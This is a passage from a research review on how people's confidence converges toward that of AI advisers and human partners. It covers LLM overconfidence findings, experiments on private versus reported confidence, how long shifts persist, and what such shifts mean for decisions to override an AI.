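These ratings came after the suggestion, but the label seems to have the opposite effect before any advice. *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Rémi Sanchez and colleagues in which 14 people judged which of two displays had dots moving closer to vertical. They rated their confidence before seeing a supposed partner's answer. The partner was always a computer program, but participants believed it was sometimes a human. They were less confident in their first answers when they thought their partner was a machine, although they were just as accurate and knew both partners were supposed to be equally good.

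That result is hard to explain by simple matching. If people see machines as more confident and match what they see, a machine partner should raise their confidence in their first answers. Sanchez suggests that participants assumed the machine was better and lowered their own confidence to rely on it more. Comparing themselves with the AI might also have reduced participants' convergence in the income task, where the AI actually was better than most of them. However, the machine-partner study had a very small sample of fourteen people, and their partner never stated a confidence level that they could match.

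### How well language models' certainty tracks their accuracy

If people do match an AI's confidence, it matters a great deal whether that confidence is justified. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time, feels 70% sure, and moves a fifth of the way toward the AI's stated confidence. If the AI is right 70% of the time and says so, the person stays at 70%. If an equally accurate AI says it is 90% sure, the person's confidence rises to 74%, which is further above their own accuracy and also above the AI's.

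Many language models are overconfident in this way. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

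Each model came in a base version, trained to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to act as an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues first measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. The base versions had expected calibration errors (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.04 to 0.10. The instruction-tuned versions, used in the normal chat format, had errors of 0.11 to 0.42, although they answered more questions correctly. Within each family, the larger model was better calibrated.

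Chat users normally see the confidence a model states in words or numbers, not those probabilities, and the errors in stated confidence were even larger. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the tuned models for a percentage, the calibration error ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. These figures probably overstate the error an ordinary user would encounter, because the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Three of the four were always wrong, so a model that expressed high confidence in every answer attributed to it would have a very large calibration error. A user normally sees only the option the model prefers, which is right much more often.

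The models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. When the researchers presented the same answer as coming from the user, the models' stated confidence fell by an average of 18 percentage points. The drop was under 2 points for the larger Llama model but 35 for the larger Qwen model. When the models rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", the average drop was 27 points after the researchers converted the ratings to numbers.

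This suggests a way to make the confidence that people see more realistic without retraining the model. After the model answers, the software can present the answer back to it as though the user had proposed it, then ask how likely the answer is to be right. In the tests, this reduced the calibration error of stated percentages by an average of 0.18, but most of the models remained substantially overconfident.

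## Do people come to feel more certain, or only say so?

The income experiment recorded what people entered on a slider, and people can change how sure they say they are (public confidence) without changing how sure they feel (private confidence). A radiologist who starts writing "80%" for a feeling they used to report as "70%" will still override the software in the same cases as before, but one who has come to feel surer will override it more often. A change in public confidence alone does harm only when another person or a program acts on it, for example by choosing the more confident party's answer.

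Psychologists first described the effect in pairs of people, where they call it confidence matching. This research also provides the best evidence on private confidence, although many of the experiments used computer-generated partners that participants believed were human.

### Matching between human partners

Two people who must settle on one answer do well to follow whoever is surer, but they may not express certainty in the same way. In an example from *Investigating conversational dynamics* (2015), one partner is "almost sure" about one option while the other says "I think" it could be another, so it is unclear who is more certain. Bang (2015), in *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, asked 154 people what probability they mean by phrases such as "pretty sure" and "absolutely sure". On average the phrases fell into a clear order, but the probabilities varied widely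 between people.

Partners seem to deal with this by coming to express confidence in more similar ways. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Fusaroli and colleagues in which partners' wording for confidence converged over time. Pairs whose wording converged more also gained more accuracy from working together.

Bang's thesis, part of which became a journal article in 2017, found the same tendency in numerical ratings. In the first experiment, 30 pairs of students in Tehran saw two brief displays of striped patches and decided which display had contained a higher-contrast patch. Each student privately chose a display and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In one condition, both partners then saw the two responses, and the more confident answer automatically became the pair's joint answer. In the other, each student did the task alone. Students received feedback in both conditions,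 and their order varied between pairs.

Partners' average ratings were closer together when they worked as a pair, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.28 when they worked alone, after Bang adjusted for accuracy. A student's confidence also depended on the partner's confidence on the previous trial, but only in the paired condition. As in the income experiment, students gave these ratings before they saw the other party's answer to the same question.

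A general rise in confidence might explain the result of the income experiment, but it can't explain this one, because students were no more confident overall with a partner (an average rating of 2.94) than alone (3.00). Partners didn't become more similar in ability either, since the average gap in their accuracy was slightly wider in pairs (7 percentage points) than alone (5 points). Two further experiments, one with the same scale and one with a continuous scale, tested 15 pairs each and found similar matching over a longer series of 384 trials.

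Matching confidence works well for equally able partners but can mislead unequal ones. Suppose Cara and Dev each find half the trials clear and half murky, independently of each other. They adopt the more confident answer and toss a coin when they tie. If their ratings match, both say "high" on clear trials and "low" on murky ones.

| | Accuracy on clear trials | Accuracy on murky trials | Joint accuracy if ratings match | Joint accuracy if Cara always sounds surer |
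|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partners | Both 90% | Both 60% | 82.5% | 75% |
| Cara more able | Cara 90%, Dev 65% | Cara 70%, Dev 55% | 74% | 80% |

The equal partners gain from matching because the pair is right 90% of the time unless both find the trial murky. The unequal partners lose because Dev's "high" confidence answers are right 65% of the time, while Cara's "low" confidence answers are right 70% of the time, so the pair sometimes follows the worse answer. They would do better if Cara's ratings were always higher than Dev's.

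Real pairs showed the same pattern. Bang estimated the best joint accuracy each of the 60 pairs could have reached by using the scale differently. Pairs with similar ability came closer to that best (r = 0.68). The more accurate partners were slightly more confident, but the difference in confidence should have grown with the difference in accuracy, and it did not reliably do so.

A fourth experiment varied the partner. After a session alone, 38 students worked with four computer-generated partners, each of which they took for another student. The more confident answer again became the joint answer. Averaged over the two groups Bang tested, the ratings were as follows:

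| Partner | Partner's mean confidence (1–6) | Student's mean confidence (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.76 |
| Less accurate, unconfident | 2.24 | 3.10 |
| Less accurate, confident | 4.33 | 3.63 |
| More accurate, unconfident | 2.23 | 2.73 |
| More accurate, confident | 4.30 | 3.36 |

Students rated their confidence 0.5 to 0.6 points higher with confident partners than with unconfident partners of the same accuracy. But the first two rows show that a comparison with the solo session can be misleading. Students became more confident when their partner was less confident than they were, so their confidence moved away from the partner's. The income experiment allows only this kind of comparison.

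Students also reported higher confidence with less accurate partners, however confident those partners were. This made strategic sense, because the more accurate student needed higher ratings to keep the weaker partner from deciding for both. Students may also have felt more capable beside someone who made more mistakes. The ratings can't separate the two explanations.

More recent studies show that partners match each other's confidence even without a rule that rewards it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which partners neither talked nor made joint decisions, yet their confidence became more similar almost immediately. In their own experiment, Blanchard and colleagues had 105 pairs answer general knowledge questions. Partners' confidence drew closer within a single question, whether they talked or only saw each other's ratings. The shift appeared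 in their final judgments, not their first ones. Closer matching predicted larger gains in accuracy only when partners couldn't talk.

Confidence matching between people can also be lopsided. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which the less confident partner usually raises their confidence more than the more confident partner lowers theirs.

### Four possible mechanisms

*Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, 2025) divides the possible causes into two groups. Informational causes change what a person believes about their own chance of being right. Without feedback, people find it hard to judge how difficult a task is. If an equally able partner is usually 90% sure, the task may be easier than it feels, so a sensible person would both feel and report more confidence.

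Normative causes change only the confidence people report. When a pair adopts whichever answer was given with more confidence, someone with a very confident partner has to give higher ratings to influence the decision, and someone with a hesitant partner has to give lower ones to avoid deciding everything. People may also want to share influence fairly or to fit in.

Friedemann and colleagues mention imitation alongside these social motives, but people can imitate without a motive. They pick up each other's vocabulary and sentence structure in conversation, and they might pick up numbers in the same way. They might also relearn how to use the rating scale. People begin an experiment without knowing how certain they should feel to answer "80%", and another party's ratings offer a hint. Bang interprets matching as a change in how people turn an inner sense of certainty into a rating, although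 ratings alone can't show that the inner sense stayed the same.

| Mechanism | Private confidence | When the effect should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's confidence as evidence about difficulty | Changes | No feedback, partner of similar ability |
| Gaining or sharing influence | Stays the same | The more confident answer wins |
| Imitation | Stays the same | The partner's ratings are often visible |
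| Relearning the scale | Stays the same | The scale is unfamiliar |

The mechanisms can operate together. To test for the first, researchers need evidence of private confidence that doesn't rely on the rating scale.

### Requests for a second look

Friedemann and colleagues studied people's requests for more information in two experiments, with 29 and 59 participants in the final samples. In the first, participants saw two boxes of dots for 300 milliseconds, chose the box with more dots, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. The researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person during practice to bring accuracy to about 72%.

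On two-thirds of trials, participants then saw a partner's answer and confidence. On the remaining third, they could look at an easier version of the same display before making a final choice. A second look took time but had no other penalty. Participants didn't know which kind of trial they were on when they gave their first rating, so they couldn't adjust it to the kind of trial.

The researchers told participants that their partners were earlier participants who had done about as well as they had during practice. A computer actually generated both partners, and each was right about 80% of the time. One averaged about 67% confidence and the other about 92%, and each participant worked with both in random order. Unlike the income experiment, this one compares two partners with the same accuracy but different confidence.

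Each participant did two versions of the task on separate days. In one version, they got no feedback and made no joint decision. In the other, they got feedback on every trial, and the more confident answer became the joint decision. In the second experiment, participants judged dots in one version and colors in the other, so that what they learned about their ability in one session would be less likely to affect the next.

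A request for a second look can indicate how confident someone privately feels, because a person who already feels sure has little to gain from one. In support of this reading, participants in both experiments asked for a second look on about 46% of trials where their first answer was wrong, but only about 36% of trials where it was right. The second look was also useful, raising accuracy from 68% to 87% in the first experiment.

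Requests are especially useful in the version without feedback, where the bonus did little to keep reports honest. It depended on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who feels sure with probability p and reports c can expect a penalty of

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

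The expected penalty is smallest when people report the confidence they feel. But for someone who feels 70% sure, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, and moving that report by three percentage points adds only 0.0009. People could therefore have shifted their reports toward their partner's ratings with almost no increase in their expected penalty.

### What the requests revealed

Participants reported more confidence with the confident partner in both versions of the task, but the pattern of their requests differed between the versions.

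| Experiment and version | Increase in reported confidence with the confident partner | Requests for a second look with the confident partner |
|---|---|---|
| First, no feedback | 4.5 points | Fewer (p = 0.09) |
| First, feedback and joint decision | 7.4 points | More (p = 0.25) |
| Second, no feedback | 5.7 points | Fewer (p = 0.10) |
| Second, feedback and joint decision | 7.5 points | More (p = 0.41) |

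The changes in reported confidence were statistically significant (p < 0.001 in every case), although accuracy was about the same with both partners. The partners' average confidence differed by 25 points, and participants' reports moved by 18% to 30% of that difference, or about 4.5 to 7.5 points. For comparison, people's confidence was only about five points higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

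The requests are consistent with a change in private confidence in the version without feedback, and with a change only in reported confidence in the other. The evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests, because none of the four differences in requests was statistically significant by itself. The critical test compares the partner's effect on requests between the two versions. The effect differed significantly in the first experiment, F(1, 28) = 4.8. Friedemann and colleagues report p < 0.01 for this test, but the F value gives a p of about 0.04. In the second, larger experiment, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

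The two experiments found effects in the same direction. Combining their results by Stouffer's method, which pools independent tests of the same question, gives p-values of about 0.007 for the difference between the versions and about 0.02 for the effect of the partner in the version without feedback. These calculations were made after the fact and treat the experiments as equivalent, although the second added a new task. They suggest that the change in private confidence is probably real, but it needs a larger replication.

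A second analysis compared requests for another look at the same level of reported confidence. With feedback and a joint decision, participants asked more often when paired with the confident partner than with the hesitant one (p < 0.05 and p < 0.01 in the two experiments). A report of "80%" apparently reflected less private certainty beside the confident partner. Without feedback, Friedemann and colleagues found no such difference (p = 0.40 and p = 0.48), as they would expect if reports and feelings had moved together. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people can change their reports without changing how they feel than that a partner changes how they feel.

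Requests are also a noisy measure. Each person had only 32 chances to ask per partner in each version, and some almost never asked while others almost always did. Patience and curiosity surely affected how often people asked. These traits should influence a person's requests equally with both partners, but they make a small effect harder to detect.

The two versions differed in feedback, in the joint decision and in what earned the bonus, so the results can't show which of these mattered. Feedback alone might keep private confidence steady, because people who know how often they are right don't need a partner's ratings to judge how hard the task is. The joint decision alone might make people adjust their reports strategically. An experiment with all four combinations of feedback and joint decision would separate their effects.

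### A different sign of uncertainty

Eye measurements suggest that private confidence may change even with feedback and a joint decision. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* reports two studies in which 12 and 15 participants judged the direction of moving dots. They too believed that their computer-generated partners were people. With a confident partner, they reported higher confidence and responded faster but were no more accurate.

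Between trials, participants' pupils were larger when they had an unconfident partner. Earlier research links larger pupils to greater uncertainty, so the researchers conclude that the partner changed participants' beliefs rather than just leading them to imitate or conform. They also recorded a brain signal that builds up as a person gathers evidence. It rose more steeply with a confident partner, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second study (p = 0.15 in the first).

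To explain the pattern, the researchers built a model in which two groups of neurons, one for each possible answer, race toward a threshold. The partner's confidence adds the same input to both groups. The winning group then reaches the threshold sooner and with a wider lead, which represents higher confidence in the model. Accuracy stays the same because neither answer gains an advantage.

The pupil result seems to conflict with the requests in the feedback version of Friedemann and colleagues' experiments. Pupils respond not only to uncertainty but also to mental effort, surprise and general arousal, as the researchers acknowledge, and this could explain the conflict. With a hesitant partner, the participant's own answer decides the joint outcome more often, and that responsibility might be arousing. The requests are more relevant to overrides because they show a person acting on doubt.

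### Which mechanisms could apply to an AI?

An AI adviser has no feelings to hurt and no wish for equal influence, so some of the normative causes should disappear when people know that their partner is a machine. *Reciprocity of social influence* (Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring, 2018) tested one of these causes directly. On each trial, participants estimated the position of a dot, saw a partner's estimate, and then either got a chance to revise their own or watched the partner revise. The researchers programmed the partner to move a long way toward the participant's estimate in one part of the experiment and to largely ignore it in the other.

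Participants moved further toward a partner who had listened to them, but only when they believed the partner was human. Yet the supposed computer influenced them more overall. They moved 42% of the way toward its estimates on average, compared with 34% for the supposed human. Evidently, people don't need to feel socially obliged to a machine to be strongly influenced by it.

*The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* likewise found that people did not rely more on a computer or robot that had deferred to them, and concludes that a machine's influence depends mainly on how competent it seems. In *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, 36 people who knew their partner was an algorithm still relied more on their own judgments, giving the algorithm's an average weight of 0.28.

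One social effect seemed to carry over to computers. Mahmoodi and colleagues found that participants rated their own performance lower when their partner had ignored them, and the ratings did not differ between supposed human and computer partners. An AI that never revises its answer might therefore make people think less of their own ability, whatever confidence it states. Any such effect would have worked against the rise in self-confidence in the income experiment.

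Older research also suggests that people can respond to social pressure from machines. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Nass and colleagues in which people completed a tutorial on a computer and then evaluated the computer. They gave kinder evaluations on that same computer than on another computer or on paper, although they later denied being polite to it. An assistant that converses fluently might encourage such politeness more than the bare percentages in the income experiment did.

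A person's wish for influence could also affect the confidence they report, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the shift in the income experiment, because participants who only watched the AI decide showed much the same pattern.

A more plausible explanation is that participants used the AI's confidence as evidence about difficulty, which fits the finding that the shift was larger without feedback. However, this inference is less sound with an AI than with a person of similar ability. Friedemann and colleagues told participants that their partners were about as good as they were, so a partner's high confidence was a reasonable clue to their own chances. A profile that is easy for a random forest may be hard for a person. Someone who knows the AI is more accurate than they are should not become as confident as the AI. Without feedback, participants couldn't measure the difference in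 accuracy, and some may have assumed it was small.

People could imitate the AI's ratings, or relearn how to use the scale, just from seeing its numbers. In the income experiment, participants gave slider ratings for 40 profiles on their own and then saw an AI's percentages, which could easily have taught them what a normal rating looks like. Li and colleagues did not measure private confidence, so their data can't distinguish this possibility from a real change in how sure people felt.

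The income task could help test this if people could buy one more detail about the stranger, at a small cost, after each first judgment. Different groups would work with equally accurate AIs that stated different levels of confidence. If people with the more confident AI reported higher confidence but bought just as many details, probably only their reports had changed. If they also bought fewer details, they would be acting on a stronger feeling of certainty, which could affect when they override the AI.

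## Does the shift last once the advice stops?

In the income experiment, people's confidence was still closer to the AI's in stage 3, after the advice had stopped. Psychologists call this persistence or carry-over, but both terms cover effects that differ widely in how far they extend. For example, a radiologist who reads knee scans with AI software might become surer of the next scan, of a whole afternoon of knee scans while the software is down, or of shoulder scans, which the software never analyzes. Stage 3 tested the second kind of effect, using 40 more profiles like the earlier ones. Li and colleagues expected the whole session, including the earlier stages, to take 30 minutes.

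### An experiment that found no carry-over

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants wrote out the steps they would take for each event. Before and after writing each plan, they rated their confidence in planning that event from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned 146 participants to receive advice from the language model GPT-4 on only the second and third events, while the other 154 worked alone throughout.

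Advice on the middle events had no detectable effect on self-confidence before the fourth event. Self-confidence fell slightly between the first event and the fourth (p = 0.011), by almost the same amount with and without advice (p = 0.997 for the difference). If everyone had received advice, this decline could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the AI.

The experiment could still have missed a small effect. If people's ratings for the first and fourth events correlated at about 0.5, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 0.23 standard deviations. A carry-over effect of 0.3 standard deviations would then be unlikely, but one of 0.1 would be quite possible.

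There was also little change in confidence to carry over. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice boosts self-confidence on the events where people receive it, but their figures support this only for people who began unsure. After the second and third events, average self-confidence was the same with and without advice (p = 0.999). People's ratings after planning followed their ratings before it less closely with advice (slope 0.68) than without it (slope 0.79; p = 0.042). Someone who began one standard deviation above or below average would thus end up 0.68 standard deviations from it with advice and 0.79 without. Advice slightly raised the confidence of unsure people and slightly lowered that of sure people, so any carry-over might have followed the same pattern and left the average unchanged.

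Advice clearly raised people's confidence in the AI on those two events, by 0.24 standard deviations. By the fourth event, this effect was also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068).

### Why the two experiments might disagree

| | Income experiment | Event-planning experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's stated confidence | A percentage for every profile | None |
| Cases with the AI | 40 | 2 |
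| Task | Yes-or-no guesses | Open-ended plans |
| Confidence rating | Chance that an answer just given is right | Confidence in a plan not yet written |
| Group that never had an AI | No | Yes |
| Later, without the AI | Gap to the AI's confidence 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start | Same change in self-confidence in both groups |

The planning advice included no confidence figure for people to match. They may have assumed that the AI was confident, as people did with the robots and algorithms that Colombatto and Fleming studied, but nobody measured this. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI's stated confidence has a lasting effect. It is better evidence against one of the rival explanations for the income result, that simply working with an AI leaves people surer of themselves. However, two encounters may have been too few to produce that effect.

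Colombatto and colleagues point to the small number and variety of advised events. Getting help with a recruitment event may not have taught participants anything about how well they would plan a camping trip, so they may have fallen back on what they already believed about themselves. Most adults have some idea of how they would manage a dinner party, but few have experience guessing incomes from census data, so participants in the income experiment had weaker beliefs about their own ability when they saw the AI's percentages. The income profiles were also all of one kind, so a shift in confidence could carry over to stage 3 much more easily.

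The planning experiment gave better evidence about causes because it had a control group, but the income experiment had a more plausible source of lasting influence. Both results would follow if stated confidence had a real effect that built up slowly. They would also follow if nothing carried over and the income result came from practice at the task.

### Partners whom people believed to be human

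Research on human pairs gives one reason to expect the shift to fade. Pescetelli and Yeung (2022), in *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, found that partners' average confidence moved closer together and that this affected both joint and individual accuracy. They suggest that partners do this to remove differences unrelated to the task, such as one person's habit of sounding sure, while preserving the difference between clear and unclear cases. That adjustment has no use once the partner leaves, so people might drift back to their old habits. To check this, researchers would need to test partners again after they separate.

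Andreassen, Frith and Yon studied a similar shift in *Current Biology* and found that it persisted. According to Birkbeck's *Confidence is contagious, scientists find*, the university's own account, over 200 people made difficult perceptual judgments alone and alongside a partner they believed was a person. An algorithm controlled the partner and made it either consistently confident or consistently unsure. People became more confident with the confident partner and less confident with the unsure one, and these differences remained when they worked alone again.

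This is stronger evidence that the shift lasts than stage 3 of the income experiment, because practice or the comfort of working with someone could not have moved confidence both up and down. It is indirect evidence about AI, since participants thought they were working with a human.

The researchers take the solo ratings as a sign that private confidence had changed. People rating alone had nobody to impress and no joint decision to influence, so those motives can't easily explain the effect. However, someone who had only changed how they used the rating scale would probably keep doing so alone, so a behavioral measure, such as how often people ask for a second look, would be more convincing.

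It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Science Focus' *A seriously weird study just proved confidence is contagious* reports that participants made judgments alone, then with the partner, then alone again, and repeated this sequence many times. The solo judgments may therefore have come soon after participants last worked with the partner. Birkbeck reports that the researchers want further work on how long such changes last.

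### From one judgment to the next

Confidence carries over between successive judgments even without an adviser. In *Confidence Leak in Perceptual Decision Making*, Rahnev, Koizumi and colleagues (2015) showed people 40 letters for one second, a mix of red and blue Xs and Os. Participants first judged which letter was more common and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, then did the same for the colors. The letters and colors were unrelated, but each extra point of confidence about the letters predicted 0.22 points more confidence about the colors, after the researchers controlled for accuracy, response time and the difficulty of the color question.

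Rahnev and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. If lapses in attention explained the link, people should have judged the colors less accurately after a mistake about the letters, but there was no significant difference. If slow changes in mood explained it, the link should have been weaker within short runs of trials, but it was just as strong within runs of five. In a second experiment, people used a mouse to rate their confidence in one judgment and showed their confidence in the other by either answering or taking a small guaranteed reward. The link remained, so it didn't come from pressing the same key twice.

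Their explanation is that difficulty tends to persist in everyday life. Fog makes everything harder to see, so feeling unsure about one object is a reason to feel unsure about the next. In an experiment with randomly ordered trials, carrying confidence over from one trial to the next only adds noise. Consistent with this, people with more confidence leak had lower metacognitive sensitivity (r = −0.36, or −0.26 without four outliers).

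Confidence in one judgment commonly carries over to the next, but the effect is brief. Bocheva, Xue and Rahnev reanalyzed 26 experiments with 1,876 participants in *Serial effects in choice and confidence modulate each other* and found this carryover, called confidence leak, in every one. On average, a one-point difference in confidence predicted a difference of 0.24 points on the next trial in perception tasks and 0.10 in memory tasks. The link was much weaker between judgments five or ten trials apart. In the memory tasks, it disappeared when people's answers differed from their previous ones.

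Confidence leak could account for part of the shift while the AI is present. In the advisor groups of the income experiment, the gap between people's average confidence and the AI's was 7.9 points for first judgments and 3.0 for final ones, so seeing the advice typically raised confidence by about five points. If 10% to 24% of that increase carried over to the next first judgment, it would account for 0.5 to 1.2 points of the total shift of a little over two points. This is speculative, because the leak studies involved no advice, and participants who only watched the AI decide showed much the same shift without entering a final judgment.

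Confidence leak, the carryover from one judgment to the next, fades too quickly to explain the stage 3 effect. If 24% of a temporary rise in confidence carries over each time, a five-point rise shrinks to 1.2 points on the next case, 0.3 on the one after and less than 0.1 on the third. An effect that shows up in the average of 40 later profiles must come from something slower, such as a changed belief about the task or a new way of using the scale.

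### How fast might a slower effect fade?

A toy model shows what such an effect could look like. The rates are invented for illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that a person's usual confidence is 70% and the AI's is 80%. After each case, the person's confidence c moves 2% of the way to the AI's level and 3% of the way back to its usual level:

new c = c + 0.02(80 − c) + 0.03(70 − c)

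When the AI is gone, only the pull back to 70 remains.

| Point in time | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% |
| After 2 cases with the AI | 70.4% |
| After 40 cases with the AI | 73.5% |
| After 10 more cases without it | 72.6% |
| After 40 more cases without it | 71.0% |

In the second row, two encounters might produce a shift of only 0.4 points. An experiment with 300 people would hardly be able to detect a shift that small, even if 40 encounters had a clear effect.

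Stage averages are also a poor guide to how long an effect lasts. In the model, 70% of the shift has disappeared by the end of the 40 solo cases, but average confidence over those cases is still 2.0 points above the starting level, compared with 2.3 points over the 40 cases with the AI. Comparing only the averages would suggest that about 90% of the shift had survived. In the income experiment, the corresponding figure was about 70%, which the model would reproduce if the pull back to normal were a little over 4% per case. If so, most of the effect had gone by the last profile. Li and colleagues' data could provide a first check, because a fading effect should make the gap between participants' confidence and the AI's wider at the end of stage 3 than at the beginning.

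For someone who uses an AI every day, the shift would never wear off completely, because each new encounter would renew it. The level at which their confidence settles therefore matters more than the fading. In the model, confidence settles at 74% with constant use and at about 72.5% if the AI is present for every other case.

To measure how fast the effect fades, researchers could give one group an AI that states high confidence, another an equally accurate AI that states low confidence, and a third no AI. They could then test everyone alone over the next ten cases, after 40 cases, and a day and a week later. The difference between the two AI groups should halve every 23 solo cases if the effect fades as the model assumes, or stay the same if people have permanently relearned the scale.

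The longer delays would also show whether the shift fades with time or only with practice. In the model, confidence changes only when the person judges a case, so someone who stops after the 40 cases with the AI would still be at 73.5% a week later. If the shift fades with time alone, that person would return close to 70%. Comparing a group that judges cases alone during the delay with a group that judges none would distinguish these possibilities. A final block on an unrelated task, such as judging which of two cities is larger, would test whether people had become more confident in general or only about incomes.

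None of the experiments described here tracked the effect of a confident partner or AI over days. Friedemann and colleagues did bring their participants back two to seven days after the first session, and in their first experiment the results depended partly on which version of the task people had done first, so something evidently carried over. But everyone worked with both a confident and a hesitant partner in each session, so the carryover could just as well have come from what people learned about their own accuracy from the feedback.

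## Does convergence damage the self-assessment needed to override well?

Picking up some of an AI's confidence harms a person only if it makes them worse at deciding when to override the AI. Suppose half of all scans feel clear to a radiologist, who is right on 75% of them. The other half feel doubtful, and the radiologist is right on 53% of those. The radiologist starts out rating these scans at exactly 75% and 53%, so the ECE is 0. The AUROC2, which measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, is 0.62. Overall accuracy is 64%, about the same as in the income experiment.

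The override rule is to keep one's own answer when it is more likely to be right than the AI's. If the AI is right on 70% of both clear and doubtful scans, the radiologist should keep their own answers on the clear scans and defer on the doubtful ones, which gives a final accuracy of 72.5%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the radiologist should always defer. Convergence could disrupt these decisions through a uniform shift, a collapse or copying.

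### Uniform shift, collapse and copying

A uniform shift adds the same amount to every rating. With 12 extra points, the radiologist rates clear scans at 87% and doubtful ones at 65%. The radiologist then overrides the 80% AI on clear scans, but would be right in only 43% of those disagreements if their errors are independent. Final accuracy falls from 80% to 77.5%. With the 70% AI, decisions don't change, because 87 is still above 70 and 65 is still below it. The ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before, so a radiologist who learned that "87" really means 75 would again make the best decisions.

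A small uniform shift in confidence does limited harm. If a person was well calibrated beforehand, the shift changes their decision only when the AI's chance of being right lies between the person's true chance and their inflated rating. The resulting wrong overrides lower accuracy, on average, by less than the size of the shift. A shift of two points, roughly what the income experiment found, would therefore lower accuracy by at most two percentage points in those cases. With the same shift, someone who was already seven points too confident could lose up to nine points in the cases where the shift changes their decision.

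A collapse pulls every rating to the same number. If the radiologist rates all scans at 80%, the ratings no longer distinguish clear scans from doubtful ones, and AUROC2 drops to 0.5. A radiologist who believes the 80% will override the 70% AI every time and finish with 64% accuracy. Learning the true record helps only partly. Across all scans, the radiologist is right in 43% of disagreements with this AI, so the best remaining policy is to defer every time, which gives 70% accuracy. That policy gives up the useful overrides on clear scans, where the radiologist would have been right in 56% of disagreements.

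| Ratings on clear and doubtful scans | AUROC2 | Final accuracy with a 70% AI | Final accuracy with an 80% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 75% and 53% | 0.62 | 72.5% | 80% |
| Uniform shift: 87% and 65% | 0.62 | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Uniform shift, once the radiologist knows their record | 0.62 | 72.5% | 80% |
| Collapse: 80% and 80% | 0.50 | 64% | 72% (tossing a coin to break ties) |
| Collapse, once the radiologist knows their record | 0.50 | 70% | 80% |

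Copying means adopting the AI's confidence case by case. Suppose the 70% AI is right on 80% of one half of the scans and 60% of the other, reports those figures as its confidence, and has difficulty with different scans than the radiologist does. A radiologist whose own ratings are accurate should override the AI on scans they find clear when its confidence is 60%, and defer on the rest, for a final accuracy of about 74%. If their ratings merely repeat the AI's, the two are equal in every disagreement, so the radiologist can't use them to decide when to override. The best they can do is always defer, which gives 70%.

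Copying is harder to detect than a collapse because the ratings still vary. They can even still separate right answers from wrong ones if the person and the AI often find the same cases hard. For example, if the radiologist is right on 72% of the scans where the AI's confidence is 80% and on 56% of those where it is 60%, the copied ratings have an AUROC2 of 0.59. That is close to the original 0.62, but the ratings are useless for deciding whether to trust the radiologist or the AI. To detect copying, researchers would have to check whether people's confidence still predicts who is right among cases where the AI is equally confident.

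Copying can affect first judgments only if people learn which kinds of case the AI usually rates with high confidence. Copying is a more obvious danger in final judgments, when the AI's confidence figure is on the screen.

### Do the ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones?

The clearest evidence comes from the second-look experiments by Friedemann and colleagues, whose participants believed their computer-generated partners were people. Participants reported more confidence with the confident partner than with the hesitant one, but their AUROC2 was the same with both, at 0.66 in the first experiment and 0.67 in the second. Their accuracy barely differed between partners, so the AUROC2 scores are comparable. This pattern is consistent with a uniform shift in confidence.

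The null result is fairly precise. Friedemann and colleagues' test statistics imply a 95% margin of error of at most about 0.025 for the difference in the second experiment. A full collapse would have lowered AUROC2 by 0.17, and even a partial one should have been detectable.

This evidence comes from comparing a confident partner with a hesitant one, so it would not reveal any loss of sensitivity that both partners caused equally. It also can't test for copying, because the partners' confidence varied at random from trial to trial and participants couldn't learn which displays would make a partner confident.

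In the income experiment, Li and colleagues instead correlated people's accuracy with their average self-confidence in each stage, to see whether more accurate people were also more confident. The correlation was 0.17 in stage 1 (p = 0.005), 0.06 in stage 2 (p = 0.34) and 0.03 in stage 3 (p = 0.69). Li and colleagues conclude that the link between confidence and accuracy was disrupted and that people's calibration was poorer overall.

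Metacognitive sensitivity concerns how one person's confidence varies between their own answers, which this correlation doesn't measure. Suppose everyone in a group averages 80% confidence but always rates their right answers higher than their wrong ones. There would be no correlation across people, because everyone has the same average, yet each member would know which answers to defend. If each member instead gave all their answers a single rating equal to their own accuracy, the correlation would be perfect, but nobody could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

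The drop in the correlation may also be due to chance. Li and colleagues report that the correlation was significant in stage 1 but not later, and they report no test of the drop itself. A rough test that treats the stages as separate samples of 270 people gives p = 0.18 for the drop to stage 2 and p = 0.09 for the drop to stage 3. A proper test would account for the same people taking part in every stage, which would probably make it somewhat more sensitive.

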